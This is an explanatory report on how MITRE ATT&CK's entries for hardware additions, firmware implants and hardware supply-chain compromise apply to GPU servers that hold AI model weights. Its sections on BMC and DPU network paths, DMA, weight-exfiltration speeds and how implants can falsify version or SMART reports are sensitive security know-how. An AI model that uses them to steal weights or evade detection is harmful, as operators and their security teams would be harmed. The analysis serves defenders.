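# How MITRE ATT&amp;CK Covers Hardware Additions, Firmware Attacks and Hardware Supply-Chain Compromise

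## How ATT&CK is organised and what a GPU server contains

MITRE ATT&CK is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against computer systems. MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres, began it in 2013 and updates it twice a year. Security teams use it to decide which attacks to watch for, to rehearse those attacks, and to find the ones they would miss. Most entries concern software on a running computer, such as malicious scripts, and stolen passwords. A small number concern hardware and firmware, the software that is stored inside a component and runs before or beneath the operating system. In these attacks, someone plugs in a rogue device, rewrites a server's firmware, or alters the machine before the buyer receives it.

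Such attacks matter a good deal for the servers that run large AI models, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model.

### The catalogue and its vocabulary

The ATT&CK catalogue began on a research network inside MITRE, where one team imitated known attackers and another tried to detect them (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, *MITRE ATT&CK*, 2018). The first public version, from May 2015, had 96 techniques and dealt mainly with Windows. ATT&CK now has separate parts for company networks and cloud services (Enterprise), phones (Mobile) and industrial control systems (ICS). Servers belong to Enterprise. In version 20, released on 13 October 2026, Enterprise has 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques, 44 mitigations, 703 detection strategies and 1,770 analytics (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

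For example, attackers who have stolen files often upload them to a commercial service such as Dropbox, because traffic to Dropbox looks normal on many networks. In ATT&CK, the tactic is the attacker's aim, here Exfiltration, or getting data out. The technique is the method, Exfiltration Over Web Service (T1567), and the sub-technique is a narrower form of it, Exfiltration to Cloud Storage (T1567.002). A technique can serve several tactics, but a sub-technique has only one parent technique. The tactics occasionally change. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for April record the split of Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment, so older writing on firmware attacks uses a label that no longer exists.

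Each entry also has procedure examples, which are documented real uses. The May 2026 revision of MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* (2020) lists 44 for cloud storage: 25 attacker groups, 16 pieces of software and 3 campaigns. In one campaign, the intruders used Rclone, a legitimate copying program, to send a victim's shared files to the storage site MEGA at a capped transfer speed. The examples come mostly from published threat intelligence and incident reports, according to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so their number reflects what investigators have found and chosen to publish.

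The platform is the system on which the attacker operates. ATT&CK lists Windows, Linux, macOS and ESXi (VMware's system for running virtual machines) as the platforms for cloud-storage exfiltration. Other Enterprise techniques cover network devices, containers and several kinds of cloud service.

A mitigation is a preventive measure. The cloud-storage entry has one, Restrict Web-Based Content (M1021), which in practice means a web proxy that blocks storage services the organisation has not approved. MITRE reuses the same 44 mitigations across all of Enterprise. Strom and colleagues explain that when MITRE links no mitigation to a technique, it does so deliberately, to show that prevention may not be possible.

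In October 2025, MITRE replaced ATT&CK's free-text detection notes with detection strategies and analytics (*Updates*, 2025). A strategy is the general approach to detecting a technique, and an analytic is the logic for one platform (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Unveils ATT&CK v18 With Updates to Detections, Mobile, ICS*, 2025). MITRE's *Detection Strategy for Exfiltration to Cloud Storage* (2025), for example, has analytics for four platforms. On Windows, the defender looks for a program that doesn't normally upload files, such as Excel, reading large local files and then connecting to a storage service. This requires logs of programs starting, files opening and network connections. The defender also sets local values, such as which accounts may use cloud storage and how much data in one session counts as abnormal, for which MITRE's example is anything over 10 megabytes.

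The four analytics use eleven log sources. The attacked machine's own operating system or virtualisation software writes ten of them, and the other, in the Linux analytic, consists of traffic records from a network monitor. This design is sensible for detecting uploads to Dropbox, where the attacker usually runs programs on top of a working operating system, but it is poorly suited to detecting an attacker who works below that level.

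Enterprise has 706 techniques and sub-techniques combined and 703 detection strategies, close to one each, so a defender learns very little from the fact that a technique has a strategy. It matters more which logs the analytics require and whether anybody collects them. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist and call coverage of every technique unrealistic. They leave each organisation to decide whether "covered" means that it keeps the data, raises an alert, blocks the action or has tested its defences.

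### The parts of one current server

NVIDIA's DGX B300 is a server for training and running AI models. Its two Intel Xeon processors run the operating system and prepare work for its eight GPUs, which do the model's arithmetic. The Xeon processors have 2 terabytes of memory as standard. Each GPU has 288 gigabytes of its own, for a total of 2.3 terabytes across the eight.

The server also contains parts that buyers rarely think of as computers. The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a replaceable module. Administrators can use it to view the server's screen and operate its keyboard remotely, and to attach remote storage. Eight ConnectX-8 network cards connect the GPUs to other servers, and two BlueField-3 cards connect the machine to the storage and management networks. A BlueField is a DPU, a network card with its own processors and operating system, though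 the owner can set it to work as a plain network card. PCIe, the internal bus, links nearly all of this together through switches.

| Part | Own firmware | Direct access to host memory | Network path outside the host's operating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main processors | System firmware, in a flash chip | It is their own memory | No |
| GPUs | Yes | Yes | Links to the other GPUs in the server |
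| ConnectX-8 network cards | Yes | Yes | Can move GPU data without the operating system handling each packet |
| BlueField-3 DPUs | Yes, plus an operating system | Yes | Yes |
| BMC | Yes | Depends on the chip and the board's settings | Yes, through its own port |
| Drives | Yes | Yes | No |
| PCIe switches | Yes | They carry other devices' transfers | No |

The table leaves out many smaller parts. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 System Firmware Update Guide Version 26.08.1* lists firmware versions for 21 components, including the power supplies, the chips that control power and reset signals, and a second management controller for the tray that holds the GPUs. Several suppliers wrote this code. The PCIe switches come from Broadcom, the power supplies from Delta and the cache drives from Micron. NVIDIA's larger designs also have many components. According to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*, one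 compute tray of the rack-sized GB300 NVL72 has four GPUs, two main processors, four ConnectX-8 chips and five drives.

System firmware, often still called BIOS, is stored in a flash memory chip on one of the server's circuit boards, not on a drive. Wiping the drives and reinstalling Linux therefore doesn't change it, or the firmware in the BMC, the network cards and the GPUs.

### Direct memory access

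A drive or network card can read and write memory by itself, at an address given to it by its driver, the piece of the operating system that runs the device. This is called direct memory access, or DMA. Fast hardware depends on it because devices would be slow if the main processor had to copy every byte.

It also means that a device with malicious firmware can try addresses that the driver never gave it. Modern processors include a guard against this, the IOMMU, which checks each request against a table of the memory regions that the device may use. It helps only if firmware or the operating system switches it on early and fills in the table strictly, and some operators loosen it for speed. A rogue request that succeeds starts no program and opens no file, so the Windows analytic for cloud storage would have no events to examine.

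GPU memory is exposed in a similar way. The ConnectX-8 network cards in the DGX B300 connect directly to the GPUs over PCIe, so they can move data between a GPU and the network without passing it through the main processors' memory. This makes training across many servers much faster, but it also gives the cards' firmware a direct path to the GPU memory that holds the model.

### Network paths that the operating system cannot see

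The BMC has its own 1-gigabit-per-second network port. Linux on the main processors does not handle the port's traffic, so it cannot log it. NVIDIA's *DGX B300 Firmware Update Guide* describes how an administrator can update the server's firmware through this port without involving the host. The administrator needs the BMC's address, a user name and a password. Someone who steals those details can start the same updates over the network, leaving signature checks to block malicious firmware.

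DPUs add further paths. Lenovo, which also sells servers with BlueField-3 cards, treats updating the card's operating system and firmware as a separate job. For the control servers in its cluster designs, NVIDIA specifies a BlueField-3 model with its own management port, in addition to the BMC's. The older BlueField-2 has its own BMC, and NVIDIA's *Appendix* gives the steps for upgrading it. A server with a DPU can thus contain two more computers, the network card and the management computer inside it, and an inventory that lists only "one server, running Ubuntu" omits both.

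### From power-on to the operating system

The power light on the front of a DGX B300 follows the first stages of start-up.

1. Someone connects the power. The BMC starts from its own flash memory while the main processors are still off, and the light blinks once a second. If fewer than three of the twelve power supplies work, the machine never gets further than this: NVIDIA notes that only the BMC is then available.
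2. Someone presses the power button, or sends the command through the BMC. The main processors fetch their first instructions from the system firmware, which sets up memory, searches the PCIe bus for devices and tests what it finds. The light blinks four times a second. GPUs, network cards and drives meanwhile start their own firmware, and some cards also supply start-up code for the main processors to run.
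3. The system firmware finds the boot drive and hands over to a boot loader, a short program that loads the Linux kernel.
4. The kernel takes control of memory, loads its drivers and starts ordinary programs. Security software and most logging begin here.

By the time the first security program runs, a lot of other code has already run, and some of it is still running. Restarting Linux does not restart the BMC. Different layers need different restarts to activate new firmware, according to NVIDIA's instructions. The BMC needs its own reset, while the system firmware, PCIe switches and GPU tray need a full power cycle of the system. The lowest chips, including those that check other firmware before it starts, need someone to cut external power to every power supply.

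The order matters because a program can only inspect earlier code by relying on that code. If a security tool requests the BMC's firmware version, the BMC's firmware produces the reply, so malicious firmware can return the expected version number. Reading the flash chip directly is better, but the request still passes through hardware that earlier code configured. On Intel processors, part of the system firmware also stays active in System Management Mode, a processor state whose memory the operating system cannot read, and code there can interfere with the result. Tools on the host can catch careless implants (malicious code or circuitry that an attacker leaves in a device for lasting access), but they cannot reliably catch an implant designed with the check in mind. The defender then needs a component that started earlier and that the attacker does not control, and a second machine to verify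 that component's signed report. This process is called attestation.

### Where the weights are

A company keeps the master copy of a model's weights on network storage. Servers that run the model usually hold another copy on their local drives so that they can load it quickly. The DGX B300 has eight such drives, with about 31 terabytes in total. AI companies rarely publish the size of their best models, but a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take up one terabyte. Dozens of copies would fit on the drives, and one would fit comfortably in the memory of the server's eight GPUs. The drives encrypt their contents, which protects the data if a thief pulls a drive out of the rack, but not while the server is running with the drives unlocked.

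When the model loads, its weights travel from storage through the BlueField cards, typically into the main processors' memory, and then over PCIe to the GPUs. If the model is too large for one server, or is still in training, weights and related data also pass between servers through the ConnectX-8 cards. Encryption can cover the drives and the network links, but while the model is in use, its weights are in GPU memory, unencrypted so that the chip can calculate with them.

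MITRE suggests 10 megabytes as an alarm level for uploads. A terabyte of weights is a hundred thousand times that, so a thief who sent them to Dropbox from a monitored Linux account ought to stand out. The hidden paths are slower than the main ones but still fast enough to make theft possible. At full speed, a ConnectX-8 port moves a terabyte in ten seconds, while the BMC's port would need a little over two hours. An attacker on the BMC would first have to obtain the weights, which do not normally pass through it.

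Once a model's weights are stolen, the owner can do little, because it cannot revoke a copied file as it could a stolen password or key. The thief can run the copy on any sufficiently large set of GPUs, outside the owner's monitoring and account bans, and can train it further to remove its refusals. The copy loses value only as newer models overtake it. The original stays on the owner's drives and works as before, so its behaviour doesn't reveal that a copy exists.

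## What the ATT&CK entries on hardware and firmware say

ATT&CK divides its hardware and firmware entries among five techniques. Which technique applies depends on when the attacker reaches the machine, which part they change and why.

The ATT&CK entry for an attack involving a network card in a GPU server depends on what the attacker did. If someone altered the card before the buyer received the server, the entry is Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003). If an intruder installed a malicious card in the data centre, it is Hardware Additions (T1200). If an intruder rewrote the firmware of a genuine card, it is Component Firmware (T1542.002), one of the five sub-techniques of Pre-OS Boot. If an intruder wiped the firmware just to break the card, it is Firmware Corruption (T1495). Modify System Image (T1601) covers a related case, changes to the operating system of a router, switch or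 firewall.

One attack often falls under two entries. Tampering with a device in transit gets the attacker into the network (Initial Access), and the altered firmware keeps them there (Persistence).

The table shows each entry as of the revision in the last column. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026) lists small changes to six techniques and sub-techniques, none of which are in the table, but the October 2026 release may have changed a count. The table lists Component Firmware, Bootkit and ROMMONkit with the tactics of their parent technique, and Patch System Image with the tactic of Downgrade System Image.

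| Entry | Tactic | Platforms | Procedure examples | Mitigations | Analytics | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise Hardware Supply Chain (T1195.003) | Initial Access | Linux, Windows, macOS | None | Boot Integrity | 3 | After October 2025 |
| Hardware Additions (T1200) | Initial Access | Linux, Windows, macOS | DarkVishnya | Limit Access to Resource Over Network; Limit Hardware Installation | 3 | October 2025 |
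| Pre-OS Boot (T1542) | Stealth, Persistence | Linux, Windows, macOS, Network Devices | None of its own | Audit; Boot Integrity; Limit Access to Resource Over Network; Privileged Account Management; Update Software | 4 | May 2026 |
| System Firmware (T1542.001) | Stealth, Persistence | Windows, Network Devices | Hacking Team UEFI Rootkit; LoJax; Trojan.Mebromi | Boot Integrity; Privileged Account Management; Update Software | 2 | May 2026 |
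| Component Firmware (T1542.002) | Stealth, Persistence | Linux, Windows, macOS | Cyclops Blink; Equation | Update Software | 3 | October 2025 |
| Bootkit (T1542.003) | Stealth, Persistence | Linux, Windows | Nine, including TrickBot | Boot Integrity; Privileged Account Management | 2 | After October 2025 |
| ROMMONkit (T1542.004) | Stealth, Persistence | Network Devices | None | Audit; Boot Integrity; Network Intrusion Prevention | 1 | After October 2025 |
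| TFTP Boot (T1542.005) | Stealth, Persistence | Network Devices | Not confirmed | Boot Integrity; others not confirmed | 1 | After October 2025 |
| Firmware Corruption (T1495) | Impact | Linux, Windows, macOS, Network Devices | Bad Rabbit; TrickBot | Boot Integrity; Privileged Account Management; Update Software | Not confirmed | October 2025 |
| Patch System Image (T1601.001) | Defense Impairment | Network Devices | SYNful Knock | Six, including Boot Integrity and Code Signing | 1 | May 2026 |
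| Downgrade System Image (T1601.002) | Defense Impairment | Network Devices | None | The same six | Not confirmed | April 2025; tactic from 2026 |

ROMMON is the start-up firmware of Cisco network equipment, and TFTP is a simple protocol, without passwords, for copying files to such equipment.

### Tampering before delivery and rogue devices

MITRE describes hardware supply-chain compromise in three sentences. Attackers change components in a product before the final buyer receives it, which may be hard to detect and can give them a high degree of control over the machine. The possible targets are servers, workstations, network infrastructure and peripherals. This description covers a swapped chip, a drive with altered firmware, and almost any other change made to a computer between the factory and delivery. MITRE's *Supply Chain Compromise* (2020) gives March 2020 as the entry's creation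 date and lists no procedure examples.

Its one mitigation is Boot Integrity (M1046), for which MITRE's *Boot Integrity* (2019) lists four measures. Secure Boot lets only signed boot loaders and operating systems start. A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip, records measurements of the start-up code for later checking. The other two are a password on the firmware settings and software that checks important files while the system is running. All four protect the main processors' start-up code and operating system, so they would help against a server that arrived with altered system firmware. They would do little against a chip soldered to the board, or a modified network card, that left the start-up code unchanged, because the measurements would still match.

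MITRE's wording for this mitigation also confuses two checks. MITRE advises defenders to check the integrity of the BIOS "to determine if it is vulnerable to modification", but an integrity check shows only whether someone has already changed the firmware. Whether someone could change it depends on things like write protection on the flash chip, so a BIOS can pass one check and fail the other. MITRE uses the same sentence for Pre-OS Boot and System Firmware, which suggests that nobody wrote it with tampered deliveries in mind.

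MITRE's *Hardware Additions* (2018) describes attackers connecting accessories, networking equipment or small computers to a system or network. Publicly available tools can tap or alter network traffic, send keystrokes as a keyboard would, read the kernel's memory through DMA, or set up a new wireless access point. MITRE treats infected USB sticks as a separate technique because they only carry files, without adding a new function to the machine.

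The only procedure example is DarkVishnya, a group that reached its targets' local networks by connecting cheap laptops, Raspberry Pi boards and Bash Bunny attack sticks on site. MITRE says that public reports of attackers using such devices are scarce, but that many security testers use them.

The first of the two mitigations, Limit Access to Resource Over Network, requires a device to present a certificate before the network accepts it, and gives network addresses only to registered devices. This should stop a DarkVishnya laptop. The second, Limit Hardware Installation, uses security software on each computer to block unknown accessories. Neither helps against passive tapping, the first use of these devices that MITRE mentions, because a passive tap on a cable doesn't join the network or need a computer to accept it.

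### The firmware entries

MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) covers changes to the code that runs before the operating system, and warns that host security software will not detect malware at this level.

The System Firmware page of MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) gives three examples. LoJax and the Hacking Team rootkit infect UEFI firmware, and Trojan.Mebromi modifies the BIOS. The page lists only Windows and Network Devices as platforms. It omits Linux, although the firmware is on the same flash chip whichever operating system the owner installs.

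A team that runs GPU servers on Ubuntu might reasonably filter the catalogue for Linux, and would then miss the entry on BIOS and UEFI implants. It would still find the parent technique, Pre-OS Boot, which does include Linux. The Linux analytic in MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) mostly covers changes to the boot loader, but it also includes a check for flashrom, a program that writes firmware chips. That check is most of what the Pre-OS Boot family offers a Linux team for detecting a rewritten BIOS.

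Component Firmware covers the rest of the machine, including drives, network cards and, on any sensible reading, GPUs and BMCs. MITRE's *Pre-OS Boot* (2019) says on its Component Firmware page that these parts may not have the same level of integrity checking as system firmware, yet it lists only one mitigation for them, Update Software. Another mitigation, Boot Integrity, applies to 14 techniques and sub-techniques, including Pre-OS Boot and its four other sub-techniques, but not to Component Firmware.

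Regular updates close known flaws before an attacker can use them, but they are a poor way to remove an implant because the firmware already on a device often installs its replacement. In MITRE's example, the Cyclops Blink malware patched legitimate firmware, including that of WatchGuard firewalls, as the device downloaded it, so the device was still infected after the owner's update.

MITRE gives much fuller advice on firmware for industrial equipment. The System Firmware entry of its *Modify Firmware* (2026), in the ICS part of ATT&CK, has four procedure examples and thirteen mitigations. MITRE advises defenders to compare a firmware file's hash with a trusted one before loading it. It also says that devices should reject firmware the vendor has not signed, and that only known management machines should be able to connect to those devices. These measures would also make sense for a BMC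 or a DPU, but MITRE doesn't link them to Component Firmware in Enterprise.

The example counts also need some care, because MITRE files examples inconsistently. Bootkit, which MITRE defines as malware that modifies the boot sectors of a hard drive, has nine examples. One is TrickBot, which MITRE notes can implant malicious code in a device's firmware. That would fit System Firmware better, but TrickBot isn't listed there. It is also listed under Firmware Corruption, for a module that can write or erase UEFI firmware. Bad Rabbit is under Firmware Corruption too, although it installs a modified boot loader, which is on the drive. WhisperGate, which overwrites a drive's boot record and wipes data, is under Bootkit.

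System Firmware, Component Firmware and Bootkit have 14 examples between them, while Exfiltration to Cloud Storage alone has 44. Only six of the 14 concern firmware. Three are under System Firmware, two are under Component Firmware, and the other is TrickBot, under Bootkit. MITRE records a capability rather than a particular use for TrickBot and for Equation, a group that can overwrite the firmware of some hard drives.

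The one mention of graphics hardware is in MITRE's *Firmware Corruption* (2019), which lists video cards, motherboards and hard drives as devices whose firmware an attacker might destroy. The descriptions of hardware supply-chain compromise, System Firmware and Component Firmware name neither GPUs nor BMCs. Defenders therefore have to decide for themselves how to classify a malicious BMC image. One might choose Component Firmware, while another could reasonably choose System Firmware because a BMC has its own boot process and operating system.

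### What the analytics depend on

A BMC with malicious firmware can report a normal version number, which Linux will then log. For each analytic, it therefore helps to ask which machine writes the log and which component supplied the information.

#### Hardware Additions

MITRE's *Detect unauthorized or suspicious Hardware Additions (USB/Thunderbolt/Network)* (2025) has one analytic each for Windows, Linux and macOS. The Windows version has three steps.

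1. Windows records that it has recognised a new external device (Security event 6416), or that a new disk has appeared.
2. Soon afterwards, the same user session starts a program or Windows mounts a new volume. MITRE suggests a window of 10 to 60 minutes. Sysmon, Microsoft's add-on logging tool, records the programs, drivers and files involved.
3. Optionally, there is some further sign, such as injected keystrokes, a driver for DMA, or an unfamiliar network adapter that obtains an address through DHCP, the service that hands out addresses on a local network.

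The attacked machine writes seven of the eight logs, and the eighth, the record of address leases, normally comes from a DHCP server. The Linux version needs the kernel's audit log, the system log, and lease records from a network monitor. The macOS version is similar but uses Apple's unified log in place of the first two.

When someone plugs in a rogue USB device, the operating system is usually still sound, so its logs are useful. The information from the device is less reliable. MITRE tells defenders to keep a list of trusted accessories by vendor and product number, but the accessory supplies these numbers, and an attack stick can present those of an ordinary keyboard. A network adapter can likewise copy a trusted hardware address (MAC address) from the defender's list. MITRE also suggests alerts on device names such as "RubberDucky" and "BadUSB", which would catch an attacker who kept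 the default name.

DarkVishnya's laptops might never have triggered the first two steps, which need a device plugged into a monitored computer. The address lease could have revealed them, but a device with a manually set address never requests a lease. A PCIe card installed while a server is off also causes no hot-plug event. It appears among the other cards at the next start, and the defender needs an accurate inventory to notice it.

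One of MITRE's settings, which suits data centres well, lets defenders list types of server on which any USB connection should raise an alert. MITRE's examples are domain controllers, which manage logins, and hypervisors, which run virtual machines. The rule should cause few false alarms on GPU servers, because they rarely need a new keyboard. It also works regardless of the vendor and product numbers the device presents.

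#### Component Firmware

The Linux analytic in MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.002 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) is the most relevant to AI servers. Suppose an intruder with administrator rights runs a tool to rewrite a network card's firmware.

1. The tool starts. MITRE wants defenders to notice unexpected flashing tools, but the strategy's list of log sources does not include program starts.
2. The tool sends the new firmware to the card through the kernel, with the system calls ioctl or write. The kernel's audit log records the calls.
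3. The system log records drivers that load and firmware that fails to load.
4. The defender compares the device's firmware checksum with a stored baseline.

Linux writes both logs. The intruder already has administrator rights and can switch off the audit service or delete its records, so copies need to reach another machine quickly.

The number of ioctl calls is another difficulty. Programs use ioctl to send all sorts of commands to hardware, and software that runs on NVIDIA GPUs does so constantly. A team that logged every call on a busy GPU server would have too many records to review, so it would have to pick out particular tools or device files, which MITRE does not list.

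Step 4 has a more basic flaw. MITRE expects the checksums to come from kernel audit records or from SMART, the self-monitoring system in drives. SMART normally reports data such as temperature and failed sectors, not a checksum of the drive's firmware. The firmware also produces the SMART data, so malicious firmware could falsify it. MITRE lets defenders adjust the tolerance for SMART errors, but this would help only if the implant made the drive malfunction.

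The Windows analytic checks for driver loads and "firmware integrity verification failures". The second source is more promising, but Windows has no standard log of such failures for every drive and card, so another product has to produce it. MITRE does not specify how that product should read the firmware. If it requests a copy from the device, an implant can return the original. The macOS analytic checks for unapproved kernel extensions, which are add-on drivers, and compares EFI hashes. EFI is system firmware, so the hash comparison would miss altered firmware in a drive or network card.

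All three analytics are best at catching someone who writes firmware through the host's operating system. An attacker who updates the BMC through its own network port makes no system calls on the host. If someone altered a card before delivery, the buyer's logs would not record the change. MITRE warns in its description of Component Firmware that malicious firmware can evade host defences and integrity checks, but the detection strategy still consists largely of host logs and integrity checks.

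#### Compromise Hardware Supply Chain

The supply-chain strategy (DET0368) covers attacks that are harder to detect, because the attacker has finished altering the machine before the buyer owns it. MITRE describes the broadest of the strategy's three analytics, AN1035, in four steps.

1. Firmware has an unexpected version, fails a signature check or follows a changed boot path.
2. Management tools record changes in the hardware inventory.
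3. Sensor readings or boot attestation events do not match a baseline.
4. A program starts from altered firmware, or an unknown driver loads, after the machine has booted.

The next analytic, which appears to be the Linux one, combines boot logs, hardware inventory and Secure Boot failures. It also looks for firmware images from unapproved sources. The macOS analytic uses Apple's unified log, its security event feed and the service that checks code signatures.

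Most of these signs are changes, so they may not reveal a server that was altered in transit, because the buyer's first inventory and baseline will already include the extra part or implant. If someone adds a chip at a warehouse in March and the buyer takes the baseline in April, every later comparison will match. Comparing against a baseline can work if the expected values come from the manufacturer, for example as a signed list of parts and firmware hashes, but MITRE doesn't specify where the baseline should come from.

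The suspect machine also supplies most of the information. System firmware fills in the table from which Linux reads the BIOS version and reports whether Secure Boot is on. PCIe cards identify themselves to the host. On many servers, the BMC keeps the hardware inventory and sensor readings, so a malicious BMC could avoid suspicion by reporting normal values. Boot attestation is stronger because a second machine checks the result, but AN1035 lists it as one of several event sources.

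The analytic still has some use against cruder attacks. Unsigned firmware may fail a signature check, and an added card may show up in an inventory that the buyer compares with the order. Step 4 requires the implant to start a program or driver on the host, which a network card that only copied passing data would not do.

#### Other firmware analytics

The System Firmware entry has a more specific error. The Windows analytic in MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.001 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) is meant to catch unexpected writes to BIOS or UEFI firmware, but its three logs record program starts, raw access to drives and new files. Sysmon event 9, which covers raw drive access, records reads rather than writes, and the BIOS chip isn't a drive. In practice, the defender would have to recognise the flashing tool when it starts.

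MITRE addresses false reports more directly in its entries on network equipment. It warns on the Patch System Image page of *Modify System Image* that attackers can alter the command that displays a router's software version so that it shows the number the owner expects. For ROMMONkit and TFTP Boot, defenders can also use evidence from outside the router. MITRE's *Detection Strategy for T1542.004 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) and *Detection Strategy for T1542.005 Pre-OS Boot* (2025) both use traffic records from a network monitor to find firmware transfers over TFTP. Malware on the router cannot rewrite those records, but this check would miss malware that arrived by another route.

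Similarly, one analytic in the ICS entry looks for firmware-update traffic to a device from any machine that isn't on an approved list. A data centre could apply the same rule to the network that carries BMC traffic, without having to trust the BMC or the host.

### How the text changed

Hardware Additions dates from April 2018. At the time, MITRE also had a separate catalogue, PRE-ATT&CK, for what attackers do before they break in, which it retired in October 2020. One PRE-ATT&CK entry, *Unauthorized user introduces compromise delivery mechanism*, now has only its title and a notice referring readers to Hardware Additions.

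The move to sub-techniques, also in 2020, grouped System Firmware, Component Firmware and Bootkit under Pre-OS Boot. MITRE's *Component Firmware Mitigation*, now deprecated, told defenders to keep attackers away from privileged accounts. System Firmware and Bootkit still include that advice, as Privileged Account Management, but Component Firmware no longer includes it. The advice would be just as useful there, since rewriting a network card's firmware from Linux normally requires administrator rights.

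In the October 2020 release, MITRE also introduced network devices as a platform and added or modified 13 techniques and 15 sub-techniques for it. Many of the new entries dealt with closed, proprietary operating systems on routers and switches. Pre-OS Boot reflects this focus. It has a separate sub-technique for Cisco's ROMMON, while a single sub-technique, Component Firmware, covers all drives, GPUs, network cards and BMCs.

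The largest loss came in October 2025, when MITRE replaced the old detection notes. Lex Crumpton, ATT&CK's defence lead, called the change "nothing short of a complete restructuring" in MITRE's *Inside Cybersecurity*. For hardware supply-chain compromise, the old note advised defenders to "perform physical inspection of hardware to look for potential tampering" and to compare the start-up code with a known good baseline. The new strategy expands the baseline check into three analytics but drops the physical inspection. MITRE did not move the inspection to the mitigations, so Boot Integrity is still the only one listed.

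The new format may be part of the reason the entry no longer recommends physical inspection. Analytics work on logged data, and a technician who opens a server and compares the board with a photograph doesn't automatically produce any. MITRE could have kept the advice as a mitigation, perhaps under Audit, which it already links to Pre-OS Boot. Physical inspection was the only advice in the entry that didn't rely on data reported by the suspect machine.

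When ATT&CK split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, Pre-OS Boot moved to Stealth and also stayed under Persistence. Kegley (2026) explains in *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Unpacked* that attackers using Stealth blend in with legitimate activity, while those using Defense Impairment break or disable the defences themselves. Downgrade System Image is now under Defense Impairment, according to Glexia, a security company that republishes the catalogue. The boundary is less clear for firmware, since an implant that hid in the BIOS and also turned off Secure Boot would fit both tactics. The split did not change the detection logic, and the detection strategies for Pre-OS Boot and System Firmware still carry their original date of 21 October 2025.

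Enterprise gained five techniques and four sub-techniques, but no mitigations, between the April and October 2026 releases. MITRE's October notes highlight new entries on AI-enabled attacks. They also list small revisions to most of the data types that the hardware and firmware strategies use, such as Process Creation and Firmware Modification.

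## Why the entries are short

MITRE describes hardware supply-chain compromise in three sentences, but the short entry doesn't show that the attack is rare or that buyers can do nothing about it. MITRE has rules about what counts as evidence, and it built ATT&CK around operating systems, the people who run networks, and the logs they can collect. These choices explain why the hardware entries have so few examples. They partly explain the odd platform lists and weak detection advice, but they don't explain why MITRE offers so few preventive measures.

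### What counts as evidence

A technique can enter ATT&CK without a confirmed victim. The 2018 design paper by Strom and colleagues describes four categories of evidence, and the March 2020 revision includes all four.

| Category | Evidence that attackers use the technique |
|---|---|
| Reported | Public sources describe its use |
| Reported, non-public | Private sources describe its use, and public sources show that the technique exists |
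| Underreported | Attackers probably use it, but the evidence is circumstantial or too sensitive to share |
| Unreported | No source describes its use, though security researchers may have published the method |

MITRE uses its discretion in the last two categories. For an underreported technique, it considers how credible the source is. For an unreported one, it considers how useful the method would be and how likely attackers are to adopt it. Published work by red teams, who attack organisations with permission to test their security, can be enough to include a technique because real attackers sometimes copy it. This approach suits Hardware Additions, for which MITRE can cite many security testers but only one criminal group.

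Strom and colleagues want to keep out theoretical techniques that attackers are unlikely to use because they are too difficult or achieve too little. Hiding a chip on a server's circuit board is difficult, but it could achieve a great deal for the few attackers able to do it. MITRE evidently considered hardware supply-chain compromise plausible enough to include, because the entry has been in the catalogue since 2020 with no examples.

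The bar for a procedure example is higher. MITRE needs a published account it considers reliable, and it attaches the example to a named group, a piece of software or, more recently, a campaign. A company might find an unfamiliar chip on a new server and publish photographs, but be unable to say who put it there or connect it to an intrusion. Strom and colleagues advise recording unnamed activity as a reference in the technique's description, so the list of examples could still be empty after a well-documented discovery.

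MITRE's rule against leaked or classified sources affects hardware more than most subjects. When Strom and colleagues revised the 2018 edition in 2020, they added the sentence "We do not accept leaked or classified information from any corporation or government". The rule excludes the best-known documents on intercepting equipment in transit, which Edward Snowden took from the US National Security Agency. MITRE has a reasonable argument for being strict, because it wants readers to be able to trace each claim and judge its source. MITRE also works for the US government, which may limit what its staff can do with classified documents, although Strom and colleagues don't mention this. But a reader of the supply-chain entry cannot tell whether there are no cases or whether MITRE cannot use the evidence for them.

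The evidence rules therefore explain why the lists of examples are empty or nearly empty, but not why the entries give so little advice on detection and mitigation. An entry that MITRE admits based on red-team work has the same detection and mitigation fields as any other, and MITRE could have written a page on inspecting deliveries even without a confirmed victim.

The rules also don't require one entry to cover the firmware of every drive, GPU, network card and BMC. To decide whether a behaviour needs its own technique or sub-technique, Strom and colleagues suggest asking whether it calls for different detection or mitigations, and whether defenders would treat it separately. A defender protects a BMC by restricting access to the management network and looking for firmware updates from unfamiliar machines. Neither step helps protect a hard drive, which has no network port. There is therefore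 a good case for a separate BMC entry, although MITRE would also ask for evidence that attackers have used the behaviour. MITRE also has a reason not to add one, because its 2020 reorganisation was partly intended to reduce the number of techniques to a manageable level.

Limited staff time may also keep the entries short. MITRE says in its FAQ that it tries to include most threat reporting "but can only get to so much". It relies on outside contributors and particularly asks for contributions on Macs and Linux. A server manufacturer's firmware team could probably improve the Component Firmware entry in an afternoon if someone on the team volunteered.

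### Where a management controller fits

ATT&CK's platform field names the system the attacker operates in. This works well for malware on Windows, but less well for an attacker who rewrites a server's BIOS, because they operate in two systems. They first run the flashing tool in the operating system, and the implant later runs in the firmware.

MITRE seems to record mainly the first of these. The three examples under System Firmware all involve Windows computers, which probably explains why the page doesn't list Linux. But MITRE can't be strictly limiting each page to platforms with examples, because Compromise Hardware Supply Chain lists Windows, Linux and macOS and has no example for any of them.

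Apart from operating systems, Enterprise's platforms are network devices, containers and cloud services. The parts of a GPU server fit this list badly.

| Part | Closest platform | Why it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| BMC | Linux, which many BMCs run | The Linux analytics use logs from the server's main operating system |
| DPU | Linux or Network Devices | The card's Linux is separate from the server's, and the Network Devices entries mostly concern routers and switches |
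| Ordinary network card | None | Its firmware has no user accounts or log files of the usual kind |
| GPU | None | The same, and it isn't a network device |

A BMC can count as a Linux system in principle, but ATT&CK can still offer no useful advice for it. MITRE writes its analytics platform by platform, so hardware parts without a suitable platform tend to have no analytics.

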